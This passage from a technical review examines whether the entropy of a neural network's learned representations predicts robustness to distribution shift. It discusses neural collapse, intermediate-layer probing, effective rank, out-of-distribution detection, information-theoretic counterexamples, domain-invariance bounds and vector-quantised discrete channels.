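L = L_class − (α/N) Σ log minᵢ ‖zₙ − zᵢ‖.

The sum runs over the N images in a training batch, each representation z has length 1, and the minimum selects the nearest other image. The strength of the term, α, is 0.05 in the main experiments. The slope of log r is 1/r, so the term pushes the closest pairs apart most strongly. A batch of 512 images from 100 classes contains about five images per class, so in a nearly collapsed layer an image's nearest neighbour is usually from the same class, and the term mainly keeps each class from shrinking to a point.

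The full method has two other main parts. The first is a small network on top of the encoder, called a projector, whose fixed weights encourage collapse in the projector. For the second, Harun and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with group normalisation, combined with a rescaling of the weights. Batch normalisation rescales features using statistics from the whole batch, while group normalisation uses only the image being processed.

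They trained networks on ImageNet-100, about 127,000 photographs in 100 classes. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier on each of eight other datasets, including ones of flowers, birds, aircraft and pets. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Network | ImageNet-100, ordinary | ImageNet-100, full method | Eight datasets, ordinary | Eight datasets, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
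| VGG17 | 12.2 | 12.6 | 49.5 | 41.9 |
| ResNet18 | 15.4 | 16.1 | 49.4 | 47.7 |
| ViT-Tiny | 31.8 | 32.0 | 52.7 | 52.6 |

Only VGG17 improved substantially. Most of ResNet18's average gain came from the flowers dataset, where its error fell from 41.4% to 31.4%, while its error on CIFAR-100 rose from 49.5% to 53.3%. ViT-Tiny, a small vision transformer, gained almost nothing.

These figures measure how reusable the encoder is, not how well the original classifier performs on changed images. The new classifier can learn to ignore any background detail that the encoder has kept, but the original classifier is not retrained.

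### How much of the gain came from entropy

Across the layers of VGG17, entropy and NC1 had a correlation of 0.88, so less collapsed layers had higher entropy. This fits the theory, but layers of one network also differ in depth and width, and the correlation cannot show what raising entropy does to transfer. Harun and colleagues' comparisons of VGG17 models that differ in one component are more informative:

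| VGG17 model | NC1 of the encoder | Average error on eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.18 | 41.9% |
| Without the entropy term | 1.31 | 44.6% |
| With batch normalisation | 1.40 | 52.0% |
| With squared-error loss | 2.27 | 59.6% |
| With a trainable projector | 13.95 | 39.4% |

The entropy term lowered the average error by 2.7 points. It reduced the error on all eight datasets, by 12 points on flowers but by an average of only 1.4 points on the other seven. Doubling α weakened collapse further, to an NC1 of 2.86, but raised the average error slightly, to 42.6%.

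The change of normalisation accounts for 10.1 points. With batch normalisation, the otherwise complete method had a higher error than the plain VGG17's 49.5%. This may also explain ViT-Tiny's result, since vision transformers normally have no batch normalisation to replace.

The table makes it unlikely that higher entropy explains the gain from group normalisation, even though group normalisation also reduces collapse. The model with batch normalisation and the model without the entropy term were about equally collapsed, yet their errors differed by 7.4 points. Changing the loss function changed the error by 17.7 points but barely changed NC1. The result for the trainable projector fits the view better, because the encoder was far less collapsed and transferred slightly better, though the model's error on ImageNet-100 rose from 12.6% to 15.1%.

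A smaller experiment supports the entropy term more strongly. Harun and colleagues trained VGG17 without a projector on only ten ImageNet classes and varied α. As α rose from 0 to 1, the average error on the eight datasets fell steadily from 77.8% to 65.0%, while the error on the ten original classes rose from 9.2% to 12.8%. Telling ten classes apart requires fewer distinctions than telling 100 apart, so ordinary training on ten classes probably discards more information that other tasks could use. Raising entropy may therefore help narrowly trained models most.

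### When collapse helps with new classes

Collapse can also make an encoder more reusable. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, set out to explain why ordinary classifiers trained on many classes do well on new classes with only a few labelled examples. For two classes with averages μ₁ and μ₂, they define

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²).

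V is small if both classes are tightly clustered compared with the distance between them. If training makes V small for many classes, it should also be small for new classes drawn from the same population. A few examples are then enough to locate a new class, because each example lies close to the class average.

This result and Harun and colleagues' result are compatible if their new tasks differ. Tight clusters help most when labels are scarce and the new classes resemble the old ones, but they do harm when the new task needs distinctions within an old cluster. For example, if an encoder has merged two species of bird, extra labelled photographs won't separate them.

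*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) narrows the requirement further. Learning from few examples requires the representation to be tight only along the directions that separate the classes. An encoder could keep a lot of variation in other directions, and so have high entropy, while still needing few examples.

### Evidence from intermediate layers

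If training discards useful information layer by layer, earlier layers should sometimes do better than the last on out-of-distribution data. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) proposes that large networks divide into two parts. The early layers, the extractor, build representations in which a linear classifier can separate the classes. The later layers, the tunnel, compress these representations and make them less useful on such data. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) names neural collapse in intermediate layers as the likely cause. In that paper, Harun and colleagues report that the degree of collapse depends heavily on the number of training classes, the image resolution and the use of augmentation, so the tunnel depends on the training setup as well as the architecture.

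Much of this evidence again involves new datasets with new classes. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, instead kept the original task and changed the images. They froze published networks and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on each layer, using either labelled examples of the shifted data or only the original training data.

When probes were trained on plenty of shifted examples, the best intermediate layer of a ResNet beat the usual last layer by 16.8 points on digits with misleading colours and by 6.3 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. For vision transformers, the differences on three datasets were only +1.1, +1.3 and −0.2 points. Probes trained without any shifted examples also gained from earlier layers, by 7% on the coloured digits and by 20% on the lowest-accuracy subgroup of CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

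This is better evidence for robustness than the transfer results, because the classes stayed the same and some probes were trained without shifted data. But Uselis and Oh used shifted validation images to choose the best layer. A developer without such images would not know which layer to use.

The results also don't show that more information is always better. By the data processing inequality, the raw image holds at least as much information as any layer, yet a linear probe on raw pixels is usually a poor classifier. The best layer has to keep the useful features and arrange them so that a simple classifier can use them. An intermediate layer's advantage could come from better arrangement, less reliance on spurious features, or additional information, and probe accuracy doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

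A much larger study by Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, suggests that the choice of layer matters more on harder data. Their vision experiments covered 15 models and 18 datasets. The harder a dataset was for the usual last-layer probe, the more a probe elsewhere in the network could gain, with a rank correlation of 0.87. They also trained probes on clean CIFAR-10 images and applied them to corrupted ones. As the corruption worsened, the possible gain grew and the best layer moved earlier.

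The possible gains were smaller for models trained on more data. Choosing the best position removed 15.7% of the error for the family with the least pretraining and 7.6% for the family with the most. Odonnat and colleagues suggest that broader training makes a model more likely to have already trained on similar images, but they warn that the families also differ in design and training objective. They chose the best positions using test results, so these gains are upper limits.

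Their best position was often inside the last layer, at the output of an activation function. This output is usually wider than the layer's final output, so a linear classifier has more features to use. The classifier may therefore do better there even if the activation holds no more information about the image.

### Low-entropy layers in language models

Results from language models complicate this view. Skean and colleagues tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. Intermediate layers beat the final one by between 2% and 16% on average. In Pythia, a family of models that predict the next word, the best layers often lay near the middle, where matrix-based entropy dips below that of neighbouring layers. The dip was deeper in larger models and grew during training.

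Middle layers can be useful when entropy is high, too. BERT, which reads the words on both sides of a gap, kept high entropy throughout, and its middle layers also outperformed its last one. Of two versions of Llama 3 adapted to produce better text representations, one had higher entropy than the original model and the other had lower entropy.

Skean and colleagues report a strong association between entropy and task performance across Pythia's layers. But they mainly measure it with distance correlation, which is never negative, so a high value doesn't show whether performance rises or falls with entropy. The entropy they plot also describes how much the representations of words vary within one text, whereas the tasks depend on differences between texts. A layer could give all the words of a text similar representations and still keep different texts far apart. So the dip doesn't refute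 the view that a model should distinguish more inputs, though it does rule out simply picking the layer with the highest measured entropy.

In the same study, the accuracy of most vision transformers on ImageNet rose towards the final layer, and only AIM, which predicts an image piece by piece, did best in the middle. But Uselis and Oh found that intermediate layers of ordinary vision transformers were useful under distribution shift. Odonnat and colleagues found that the last layer tends to do well on data close to the training data and lose its advantage on data further away, which may explain the difference.

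### Effective rank as a predictor

Researchers have also tried to predict how well an encoder will transfer without training any probes. *RankMe* (2022) proposed effective rank, which estimates how many directions a representation uses. The calculation follows that of matrix-based entropy, but the shares pₖ come from the singular values of the matrix of representations, which measure the strength of each direction, instead of from their squares:

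effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ).

Data spread evenly over ten directions have an effective rank of 10. Effective rank uses the singular values rather than their squares, so weak directions count for more than they do in matrix-based entropy. For two directions with singular values of 3 and 1, the effective rank is 1.75, while the exponential of the matrix-based entropy is 1.38.

*RankMe* reported that effective rank on the training data predicts how well self-supervised models, which learn without labels, perform on other datasets. Later results are mixed. In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (2026), the rank correlation between effective rank and probe accuracy on ImageNet was 0.33 for self-supervised models and 0.24 for supervised ones. For intrinsic dimension, which estimates the number of coordinates needed to describe the curved surface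 on which the data lie, the correlations were −0.46 and −0.59, so representations that were simpler by this measure tended to do better. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) found that its encoders ranked differently by effective rank than by performance on disease detection.

Studies of small language models give effective rank some support. In *MobileLLM-R1* (2025), models trained at different learning rates had similar scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, after the first stage of training. Their scores diverged after the next stage and correlated strongly with effective rank at the end of the first. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) studied 108 models and called effective rank "predictive but not deterministic" of performance. It measured the rank of the weights that turn a model's last representation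 into word predictions, so the finding concerns the representation only indirectly.

Whether a richer representation improves performance can depend on the test. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) compared 30 combinations of image and text encoders. Larger text encoders raised both the effective rank of CLIP's image representations and the accuracy of probes trained on them. But they can reduce zero-shot performance, where CLIP classifies images by matching them to written class names, without a new classifier.

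### Training for diverse features

A higher effective rank doesn't guarantee useful features, because random noise also spreads over many directions. Work on feature diversity aims more directly at keeping several features that could each solve the task. *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) argues that a model should learn all potentially useful features before any training for robustness. For example, an invariance constraint can favour shape over colour only if the network has learned shape reasonably well.

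One way to collect more features is to train several networks separately and combine their representations. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes 2023 experiments by Zhang and Bottou in which this made little difference on the training distribution. But the combined representation did substantially better when they trained a linear probe for a related task on different data. This held for both supervised and self-supervised training. According to the same source, later work found that a single larger network with the same computing budget did slightly better in distribution but worse out of distribution.

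These experiments support keeping features that look redundant during training, since a bottleneck may drop one that would still be predictive after the shift. Combining networks makes it more likely that at least one kept such a feature. But the gain again comes from probes trained on the new data.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Robust systems may also need to recognise inputs that they shouldn't classify at all. Harun and colleagues found that collapse helps with this even though it makes transfer worse. They set each model's threshold so that it accepted 95% of familiar images, then counted how many images from the eight other datasets it also accepted. In their VGG17 model, the two parts of the network compared as follows:

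| Part of the network | NC1 | Unfamiliar images accepted | Transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 2.18 | 87.6% | 41.9% |
| Projector | 0.39 | 65.1% | 66.4% |

Tight clusters leave more empty space between the familiar classes, and an unfamiliar image that lands there is easy to detect. Even so, the projector accepted nearly two-thirds of the unfamiliar images. Collapse can't be the whole explanation, because a projector with one layer instead of two was just as collapsed, with an NC1 of 0.38, but accepted 87.4% of them.

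Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They consider models trained on a single domain, such as microscope images of colon tissue. A feature that distinguishes microscope images from other images does not help tell types of tissue apart. They divide the input into class features and independent domain features, and prove that the ideal bottleneck representation holds zero information about the domain features. Keeping those features would increase the information about the input, I(X;Z), without increasing the information about the label, I(Z;Y). A model that ignores the domain may then assign a handwritten digit to a type of tissue with high confidence.

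The theorem matters only for domain features that vary within the training data. A bit that means "this is a microscope image" would be 1 for every training image, so its entropy would be 0 and keeping it would not increase I(X;Z). The bottleneck would therefore not remove the bit, though training would not reward keeping it either. The bit would also be very good at detecting handwritten digits, which is another reason not to discard features merely because they never vary in training.

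Yang and colleagues tested the idea on single-domain datasets. They held back a third of the classes in each dataset to use as unfamiliar inputs. They used DINOv2, a vision model pretrained without labels on a wide range of images, both as published and after fine-tuning on each domain. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar, averaged over ten datasets.

| Representation used to find nearest neighbours | New classes, same domain | Images from other domains |
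|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 without fine-tuning | 79.7% | 0.9% |
| DINOv2 after fine-tuning | 61.9% | 25.4% |
| Both, in two stages | 65.2% | 3.2% |

Fine-tuning made the model better at detecting new classes but much worse at detecting new domains. Yang and colleagues did not measure mutual information, and they acknowledge that a representation could contain domain information that a detector fails to use. But the results show that training on a narrow task can remove a useful signal or make it much harder to extract.

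The two findings concern different properties of a representation. Harun and colleagues' NC1 measures how tightly the familiar classes cluster, but does not measure where unfamiliar inputs land. Tight clusters make detection easier if those inputs land between them. But if the network discards everything that makes an input unfamiliar, the input may land inside a cluster, and tightening the cluster won't help detect it.

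The training data differ too. ImageNet-100 contains animals, vehicles, food and household objects, so a model needs many of the features that distinguish kinds of images just to tell its classes apart. A set of tissue images requires far fewer. Yang and colleagues argue that standard tests did not reveal the problem because most of them use training sets as varied as ImageNet.

Other researchers disagree about collapse even on more standard tests. *BootOOD* (2025) reviews several detectors that exploit the regular geometry of collapsed classes. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that a loss that pulls each class towards its centre made detection worse, and *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes failures to detect simple geometric patterns to the compression that comes with collapse. Two papers also interpret the same earlier study, by Haas and colleagues, differently. *Don't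 Collapse Your Features* cites it as evidence that scaling representations to equal length improves detection by inducing collapse early, while *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) cites it for the finding that nearly collapsed representations harm detection and that the same scaling partly repairs the damage.

A system can use more than one representation instead of relying on a single one. Harun and colleagues use the encoder for transfer and the projector for detection, while Yang and colleagues use one version of DINOv2 to check the domain and another to check the class. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) combine several layers of one pretrained model. They choose the layers with an entropy-based criterion, without using any unfamiliar examples. This improved detection by up to 10% for inputs very different from the training data and by over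 7% for more similar ones. The criterion favors layers that add information the others lack, so a layer's value depends on what the other selected layers already contain.

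## The view that what is kept matters and the amount does not

Entropy depends only on how often a representation takes each of its values. In the cow and camel example, the animal's shape and the background each take one bit. Replacing one with the other changes what the classifier does when a cow stands on sand, but H(Z) stays the same. On this view, an encoder can reach the same entropy with the right features or the wrong ones, so no value of the entropy guarantees robustness. A value rules robustness out only if it is below the label's entropy, because the representation then can't predict every label correctly on any data.

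### An XOR counterexample

Ahuja and colleagues, who proved that an entropy penalty works under certain assumptions, also give a case where it selects the wrong feature. The label Y is the XOR of two invariant bits, X₁ and X₂, except that noise flips it with probability q. Each bit is a fair coin flip, and their XOR, X₁ ⊕ X₂, is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. A third bit, the spurious feature X_spu, is a copy of the label that is wrong with probability c.

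Suppose q is 0.2 and c is 0.1 in training. After the shift, the correlation reverses and X_spu is wrong 90% of the time.

| What Z records | H(Z) | Training accuracy | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ and X₂ | 2 bits | 80% | 80% |
| X_spu | 1 bit | 90% | 10% |
| X₁ ⊕ X₂ | 1 bit | 80% | 80% |
| All three bits | 2.83 bits | 90% | 10% |

If an encoder can only choose which bits to pass on, an entropy penalty favours X_spu over the invariant pair, because X_spu takes fewer bits and predicts the training labels better. Keeping all three bits doesn't help either, because when X_spu and the XOR disagree, X_spu matches the training label more often, so the classifier always predicts from X_spu.

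The third row is different because a deep network can compute the XOR inside the encoder and pass on only the result, which takes one bit. The entropy penalty is then the same for the invariant and the spurious representation, and training accuracy is still higher with the spurious one, so the penalty neither harms nor helps. Ranking bits by entropy, as Schoots and Cope did with their models, would not identify the harmful one either, because X₁, X₂ and X_spu all have an entropy of exactly 1.

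The spurious feature in this example carries information about the label that the invariant features lack. Ahuja and colleagues note that this can happen with human labels if the object is blurred and people use the background to decide what it is.

### Splitting entropy by label and domain

If entropy mixes useful and harmful information, one can try to separate them. With D for the domain, or environment, that an example comes from, the total entropy splits exactly into three parts:

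H(Z) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;D|Y) + H(Z|Y,D).

A representation's entropy has three parts: information about the label, information about the domain that remains once the label is known, and variation within one class in one domain. An entropy penalty applies equally to every bit, whichever part it belongs to.

To apply this to the XOR example, suppose half of the training data come from an environment where X_spu is wrong 5% of the time and the other half from one where it is wrong 15% of the time. The table compares the two one-bit representations.

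| Quantity, in bits | Z = X₁ ⊕ X₂ | Z = X_spu |
|---|---|---|
| H(Z) | 1 | 1 |
| I(Z;Y) | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| I(Z;D∣Y) | 0 | 0.02 |
| H(Z∣Y,D) | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| H(Z∣Y) | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| I(Z;D) | 0 | 0 |
| I(Y;D∣Z) | 0 | 0.02 |

Only I(Z;D|Y) and I(Y;D|Z) count against the spurious feature, each by just 0.02 bits. I(Z;D) is zero for both features, because X_spu is on half of the time in each environment. *Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* penalises the within-class entropy H(Z|Y), which is lower for the spurious feature, so that penalty alone would favour the wrong feature.

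Both useful quantities depend on differences between the training environments. If X_spu were wrong 10% of the time in both environments, every quantity involving D would be zero except H(Z|Y,D), and no invariance constraint would rule out the spurious feature. The method that combines an entropy penalty with an invariance constraint also fails on Deng and Jia's example, where the spurious feature has lower entropy than the invariant one. The spurious feature separates the classes perfectly in every training environment, so it satisfies the constraint.

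Entropy can still be useful once a method has dealt with invariance. Ahuja and colleagues give an example with two kinds of spurious feature, a noisy copy of the invariant feature and a noisy copy of the label. The invariance constraint excludes the copy of the label but allows a representation that includes the copy of the invariant feature. The entropy penalty then removes that copy, because it adds bits without improving prediction. *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization* (2021) combines invariance and compression in the same way. It adds I(Y;D|Z) to the bottleneck objective, and among the features that satisfy the invariance condition, the objective favours those with the lowest I(X;Z).

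### Which part to penalise

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, explain why a robust model sometimes has to discard information. Let T record whether an example belongs to the training data or the test data. The size of the shift is

I(X,Y;T) = I(X;T) + I(Y;T|X).

The first term is covariate shift, and the second is concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. If concept shift is above zero, a model that fits the training distribution perfectly must make errors on the test distribution. A model can avoid these errors only if its representation leaves out something that predicts the label in training.

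This supports compression up to a point, but the effect depends on what the encoder drops. In the XOR example, with equal amounts of training and test data, the concept shift given all three bits is 0.36 bits. Dropping X_spu lowers it to 0, while dropping X₁ and X₂ raises it to 0.53. Federici and colleagues say more generally that discarding information is necessary but not sufficient for reducing concept shift.

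They then compared four penalties, I(X;Z), I(Z;D), I(Y;D|Z) and I(Z;D|Y), on versions of coloured MNIST with two colours and ten digits, so that they could calculate every quantity exactly. In the original version, where colour was misleading but equally common in every environment, both I(Y;D|Z) and I(Z;D|Y) worked. In a second version, where some digits were more frequent in some environments, I(Y;D|Z) worked, but I(Z;D) and I(Z;D|Y) did no better than compressing without regard to the environment. In a third version, the labels themselves were more frequent in some environments, so no representation could bring I(Y;D|Z) to zero. Only I(Z;D|Y) prevented the classifier from being misled while keeping some of the picture.

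A developer therefore has to know something about how the data arose before choosing a penalty. Even the right penalty may not be enough, because practical methods only approximate these quantities. Invariant risk minimisation, which is based on I(Y;D|Z), ended up far from the best solution in the second version. The method based on I(Z;D|Y) was unstable in the third version.

### Representations that look the same in every domain

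Many methods for distribution shift try to make the representation's distribution the same in every domain, so that I(Z;D) = 0, but this doesn't guarantee robustness. Suppose cows and camels are equally common, and an encoder outputs 1 for cows in photographs and for camels in sketches, and 0 otherwise. Its output has the same distribution in both domains, but a classifier trained on the photographs gets every sketch wrong.

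Dong, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization*, derive a bound that shows what else is necessary. Let L_t be a classifier's error on the test domains and L its average error over all possible domains. For an error measure between 0 and M that satisfies some mild conditions,

P(L_t − L ≥ ε) ≤ (M / ε√2) √I(Z;D) + 2L* / ε,

where L* is the lowest average error that any classifier using Z could achieve. In the example with sketches, I(Z;D) is 0 but L* is one half if both domains are equally common, so the bound gives no assurance. I(Z;D) also has to cover the test domains, which a developer usually can't observe. Dong and colleagues use the training domains as a substitute, and show that this works better the less the learned weights depend on the particular domains in training.

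Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, tested whether invariance and accuracy go together in trained networks. They measured invariance by how well a linear classifier could identify an image's domain from Z. In their version of coloured MNIST, each domain had its own random colours for the digits. Nearly all methods, including ordinary training, made the training domains indistinguishable, but a new domain remained easy to distinguish, and the error on it was usually above 80%. One method, at the right penalty strength, made all the domains indistinguishable, and its error on new data fell to 9%, the same as in training. A stronger penalty made the representation collapse.

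The results were different on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals in which the task is to detect tumours. Invariance across hospitals did not correlate with error on a new hospital. The researchers then froze a network that had learned from everyday photographs without labels and trained only a linear classifier on top. The hospitals were easy to tell apart in this representation, yet the error on the test hospital was 7.0%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch.

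That comparison doesn't show that keeping information about the hospital caused the improvement, because the frozen network had a different architecture and had learned from far more varied images. Galstyan and colleagues also say that the causal link is unclear. But one accurate model whose representations distinguish the domains is enough to show that invariance isn't necessary. *Respecting Domain Relations* (2020) gives the theoretical reason that only the predictions have to be the same across domains, so aligning the representations is stricter than necessary.

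Matching the distributions within each class is a stronger requirement. Galstyan and colleagues prove that if these distributions match across the training and test domains, and the model makes no training errors, it makes no test errors either, assuming each class is equally common in every domain. The guarantee does not hold when the distributions are matched only across the training domains. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) constructs datasets in which a predictor satisfies the condition in training and still fails on the test domain.

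The requirement also becomes harder to meet as the number of domains grows. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) rewards I(Z;Y) and penalises I(Z;D|Y) for every pair of domains. Each pair adds a penalty that can't be negative, so adding domains can lower the best achievable score but never raise it. The model may have to discard a feature that is reliable in most domains because it varies in one.

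Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that many methods fail because they discard too much in this way. They identify two necessary conditions for success in every domain. The model must be optimal on all the training domains, and its representation must preserve all the information an ideal invariant representation would contain. The second condition sets a minimum for H(Z) but no maximum, and an encoder can exceed the minimum and still lack the required information. Further conditions, such as training on every combination of invariant and spurious features, would guarantee success, but nobody can verify them with only a few training domains.

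### The no-free-lunch proposition

Ruan and colleagues give the most general argument against any guarantee. They compare a learned representation with a constant one, which gives every input the same value of Z. A classifier using the constant representation can only predict the most common training label for every input. They show that if the learned representation beats the constant one on some target domain of inputs that cannot occur in training, it does worse than the constant one on many other target domains.

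The proof constructs these domains. Suppose that 60% of the training images show cows, so a classifier using the constant representation always answers "cow". If the learned representation does better than the constant one on some new domain, its classifier must answer "camel" for at least one image outside the range of the training data, perhaps a camel in snow. In the constructed domain, 90% of the examples are that image, with the correct label defined as "cow", and the other 10% follow the training distribution. The constant representation is wrong only on the camels in that 10%, so its error is 4%. The learned representation has an error of at least 90%. For a deterministic encoder, any share above one half works in place of 90%, so there are infinitely many such domains.

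According to a companion result, if the encoder gives an unseen image a value of Z that no training image has, the error on some domains can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

The construction works because Ruan and colleagues assume nothing about the labels of inputs outside the training range. They do assume that the best prediction for a given input is the same in every domain, but this fixes the labels only of inputs that can occur in training. They don't assume that similar images tend to have similar labels. In practice, people would label the camel in snow by the same rule as any other camel, and a classifier can exploit that. The proposition also doesn't account for how often the bad domains occur. Under it, a domain consisting mostly of one photograph labelled against the usual rule is as valid a target as photographs from another country.

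This objection applies to every method that chooses an encoder from the training distribution alone, whether it uses entropy, accuracy or anything else.

### Why entropy might still predict robustness on average

The counterexamples show that entropy does not always predict robustness. It could still correlate with robustness well enough to be useful if networks tend to drop the same kinds of information when they compress, and if the shifts they encounter tend to alter the same kinds of features. Whether these conditions hold is an empirical question.

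Federici and colleagues found some evidence on the first point. The variational bottleneck, a practical approximation to penalising I(X;Z), did not follow the path they had calculated for the exact penalty. They explain that, with no other constraint, the architecture influences whether the network discards colour, digit or style. Entropy could therefore help predict robustness among similar networks, but the relation might change from one architecture to another.

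The gains from entropy penalties in earlier experiments also suggest that the penalties were more likely to remove harmful features than useful ones. Ruan and colleagues' penalty improved a further-trained CLIP model on all seven shifted datasets, and Ahuja and colleagues' penalty helped with unfamiliar background colours. But these experiments changed how particular models were trained, and did not test whether measured entropy predicts which of many models will be robust.

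Dittrich and Kinne (2025), in *The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency*, give a reason to expect a link between compression and robustness. They measure compression by the number of bits it takes to encode the correct labels using a model's predictions. A model that relies on a shortcut needs extra bits whenever the shortcut fails. In the XOR example, a model that predicts from X_spu with 90% confidence uses 0.47 bits per label in training but 3.00 in the reversed environment. A model that predicts from X₁ ⊕ X₂ with 80% confidence uses 0.72 bits in both. This invariant model uses fewer bits overall once about 10% of the data come from the reversed environment.

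This argument works if the reversed environment already appears in the data that shape the model, but not if the reversal first happens after training. The number of bits needed to encode the labels also differs from H(Z), which is 1 bit for both models throughout. Dittrich and Kinne present the link between compression efficiency and robustness as a prediction for others to test.

The second kind of regularity, in the shifts themselves, can't be assumed either. Galstyan and colleagues tested whether accuracy on one unseen domain predicted accuracy on another as training progressed. On coloured MNIST, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.98, depending on the method. On Camelyon17, there was essentially no correlation. The Camelyon17 evidence is limited because it covers only two unseen hospitals, but if a model's accuracy at one new hospital is a poor predictor of its accuracy at the next,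 its entropy on the training data is unlikely to be a better one.

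## Whether discrete channels make models more robust

A discrete channel puts a ceiling on total entropy, whatever the encoder learns. A code of n bits has at most 2ⁿ values, so H(Z) ≤ n. If the channel sends m symbols and takes each from a list of K, there are Kᵐ possible messages and

H(Z) ≤ m log₂ K.

A discrete channel that sends ten symbols from a list of 1,024 carries at most 100 bits. A developer can set this limit in advance, without estimating the entropy of a continuous layer. Several groups have reported that models with discrete channels are more robust, which seems to support the view that keeping less information improves robustness.

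A discrete channel caps entropy, but it also rounds the encoder's output, so slightly different inputs can produce the same message. Many discrete models also learn their list of symbols in a separate round of training, which could improve robustness whatever the size of the cap.

### How vector quantisation works

Schoots and Cope's channel used noise and a sigmoid to produce bits. Most other discrete models use vector quantisation, which became popular in neural networks through the VQ-VAE, a 2017 model for images and speech. The model has a codebook, a learned list of K vectors w₁ to w_K. The encoder turns the input x into a vector e(x), and the channel replaces it with the nearest entry in the codebook:

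q(x) = the wᵢ that minimises ‖e(x) − wᵢ‖.

q(x) tells the later layers only which of the K entries the channel selected. It therefore carries at most log₂ K bits, however many numbers each entry contains, as Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models*.

Choosing the nearest entry creates a problem for training. A tiny change in e(x) usually leaves q(x) the same, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the encoder how to improve. The usual solution is to pass the gradient straight through. As *Generative Models* (2026) describes it, the later layers compute their output from the quantised vector, but the gradient flows back as if they had received e(x) itself. Training also adds two terms to the loss for the task:

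L = L_task + ‖sg[e(x)] − q(x)‖² + γ‖e(x) − sg[q(x)]‖²,

where sg[·] means that training treats the value inside the brackets as a constant. The first added term moves the chosen entry towards the encoder's output, and the second moves the encoder's output towards the entry.

Training updates only the chosen entries, so an entry that is never the nearest may stay unused for the rest of training. *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) calls this codebook collapse and notes that it can be especially severe in large codebooks. The entropy can then be far below the cap. Researchers often report it as perplexity, 2^H, which *Distributional Matching for Vector Quantization* (2026) describes as a measure of how evenly a model uses its codebook. If a model uses only four of its 1,024 entries, each equally often, its perplexity is 4 and its entropy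 is 2 bits, although the cap is 10 bits.

Łańcucki and colleagues measured perplexity in a speech recognition network. With ordinary quantisation, perplexity was 16, or 4 bits per symbol, and the network got 16.9% of phonemes (units of speech sound) wrong. When they trained the codebook better, perplexity rose to 574, or 9.2 bits, and the error fell to 9.8%. A network without a bottleneck had an error of 11.6%, so the discrete channel helped only when the model used enough of its codebook. One version with a perplexity of 62 did better than another with 151, so perplexity did not fully determine the error. All these tests used speech from the same corpus as the training data, so they don't measure robustness to shift.

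### What rounding does to a disturbance

Suppose the encoder outputs a single number and the codebook entries are 0, 1, 2 and so on. The channel rounds an output of 1.2 to 1. If noise in the image raises the output to 1.4, the channel still sends 1, so the noise doesn't affect the later layers. But if the noise raises the output to 1.6, the channel sends 2, so a change of 0.4 in the encoder's output becomes a change of 1 in what the later layers receive.

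Whether rounding helps depends on where the outputs lie. Suppose that the entries are a distance d apart, the outputs are spread evenly between them, and a disturbance adds δ to every output, where δ is less than d. A share δ/d of the outputs then moves to the next entry, and each of these changes by d. The average change is

(δ/d) × d = δ,

the same as without rounding. The average squared change even rises, from δ² to δd. Rounding reduces the average disturbance only if the outputs cluster near the entries and away from the boundaries. The last term of the training loss encourages this on the training data, but outputs for unfamiliar data may fall anywhere.

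In *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested rounding on agents that control simulated robots. They replaced each number an agent observed with the nearest of 8 or 16 learned values, and then disturbed the observations. Their robustness score averages an agent's normalised performance over disturbances of increasing strength. Across five tasks, the mean score was 63.1 without rounding, 69.2 with evenly spaced values and 74.2 with learned ones. Part of the gain therefore seems to depend on where the values lie.

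Most of these disturbances were adversarial, so rounding may have helped partly by hiding the gradient. But the mean score under random noise, which doesn't depend on gradients, also rose, from 81.7 to 87.8.

Luu and colleagues also varied the size of the codebook. Smaller codebooks often made the agents more robust, while codebooks with 32 values gave little protection. Very small codebooks, however, reduced performance on undisturbed observations. This is fairly direct evidence that a lower cap goes together with robustness to small disturbances. But lowering the cap also makes the rounding coarser, because each value covers a wider range of inputs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the cap from the effect of coarser rounding.

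Distribution shift can also make a codebook less effective. In a second experiment, the agents learned from a fixed dataset, and the situations they later encountered could differ from those in the data. On the three tasks in both experiments, rounding raised the mean score by 4.2 points, compared with 10.4 points when the agents learned by acting. The two experiments used different learning algorithms, so distribution shift may not explain the whole difference.

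### Discrete tokens in vision transformers

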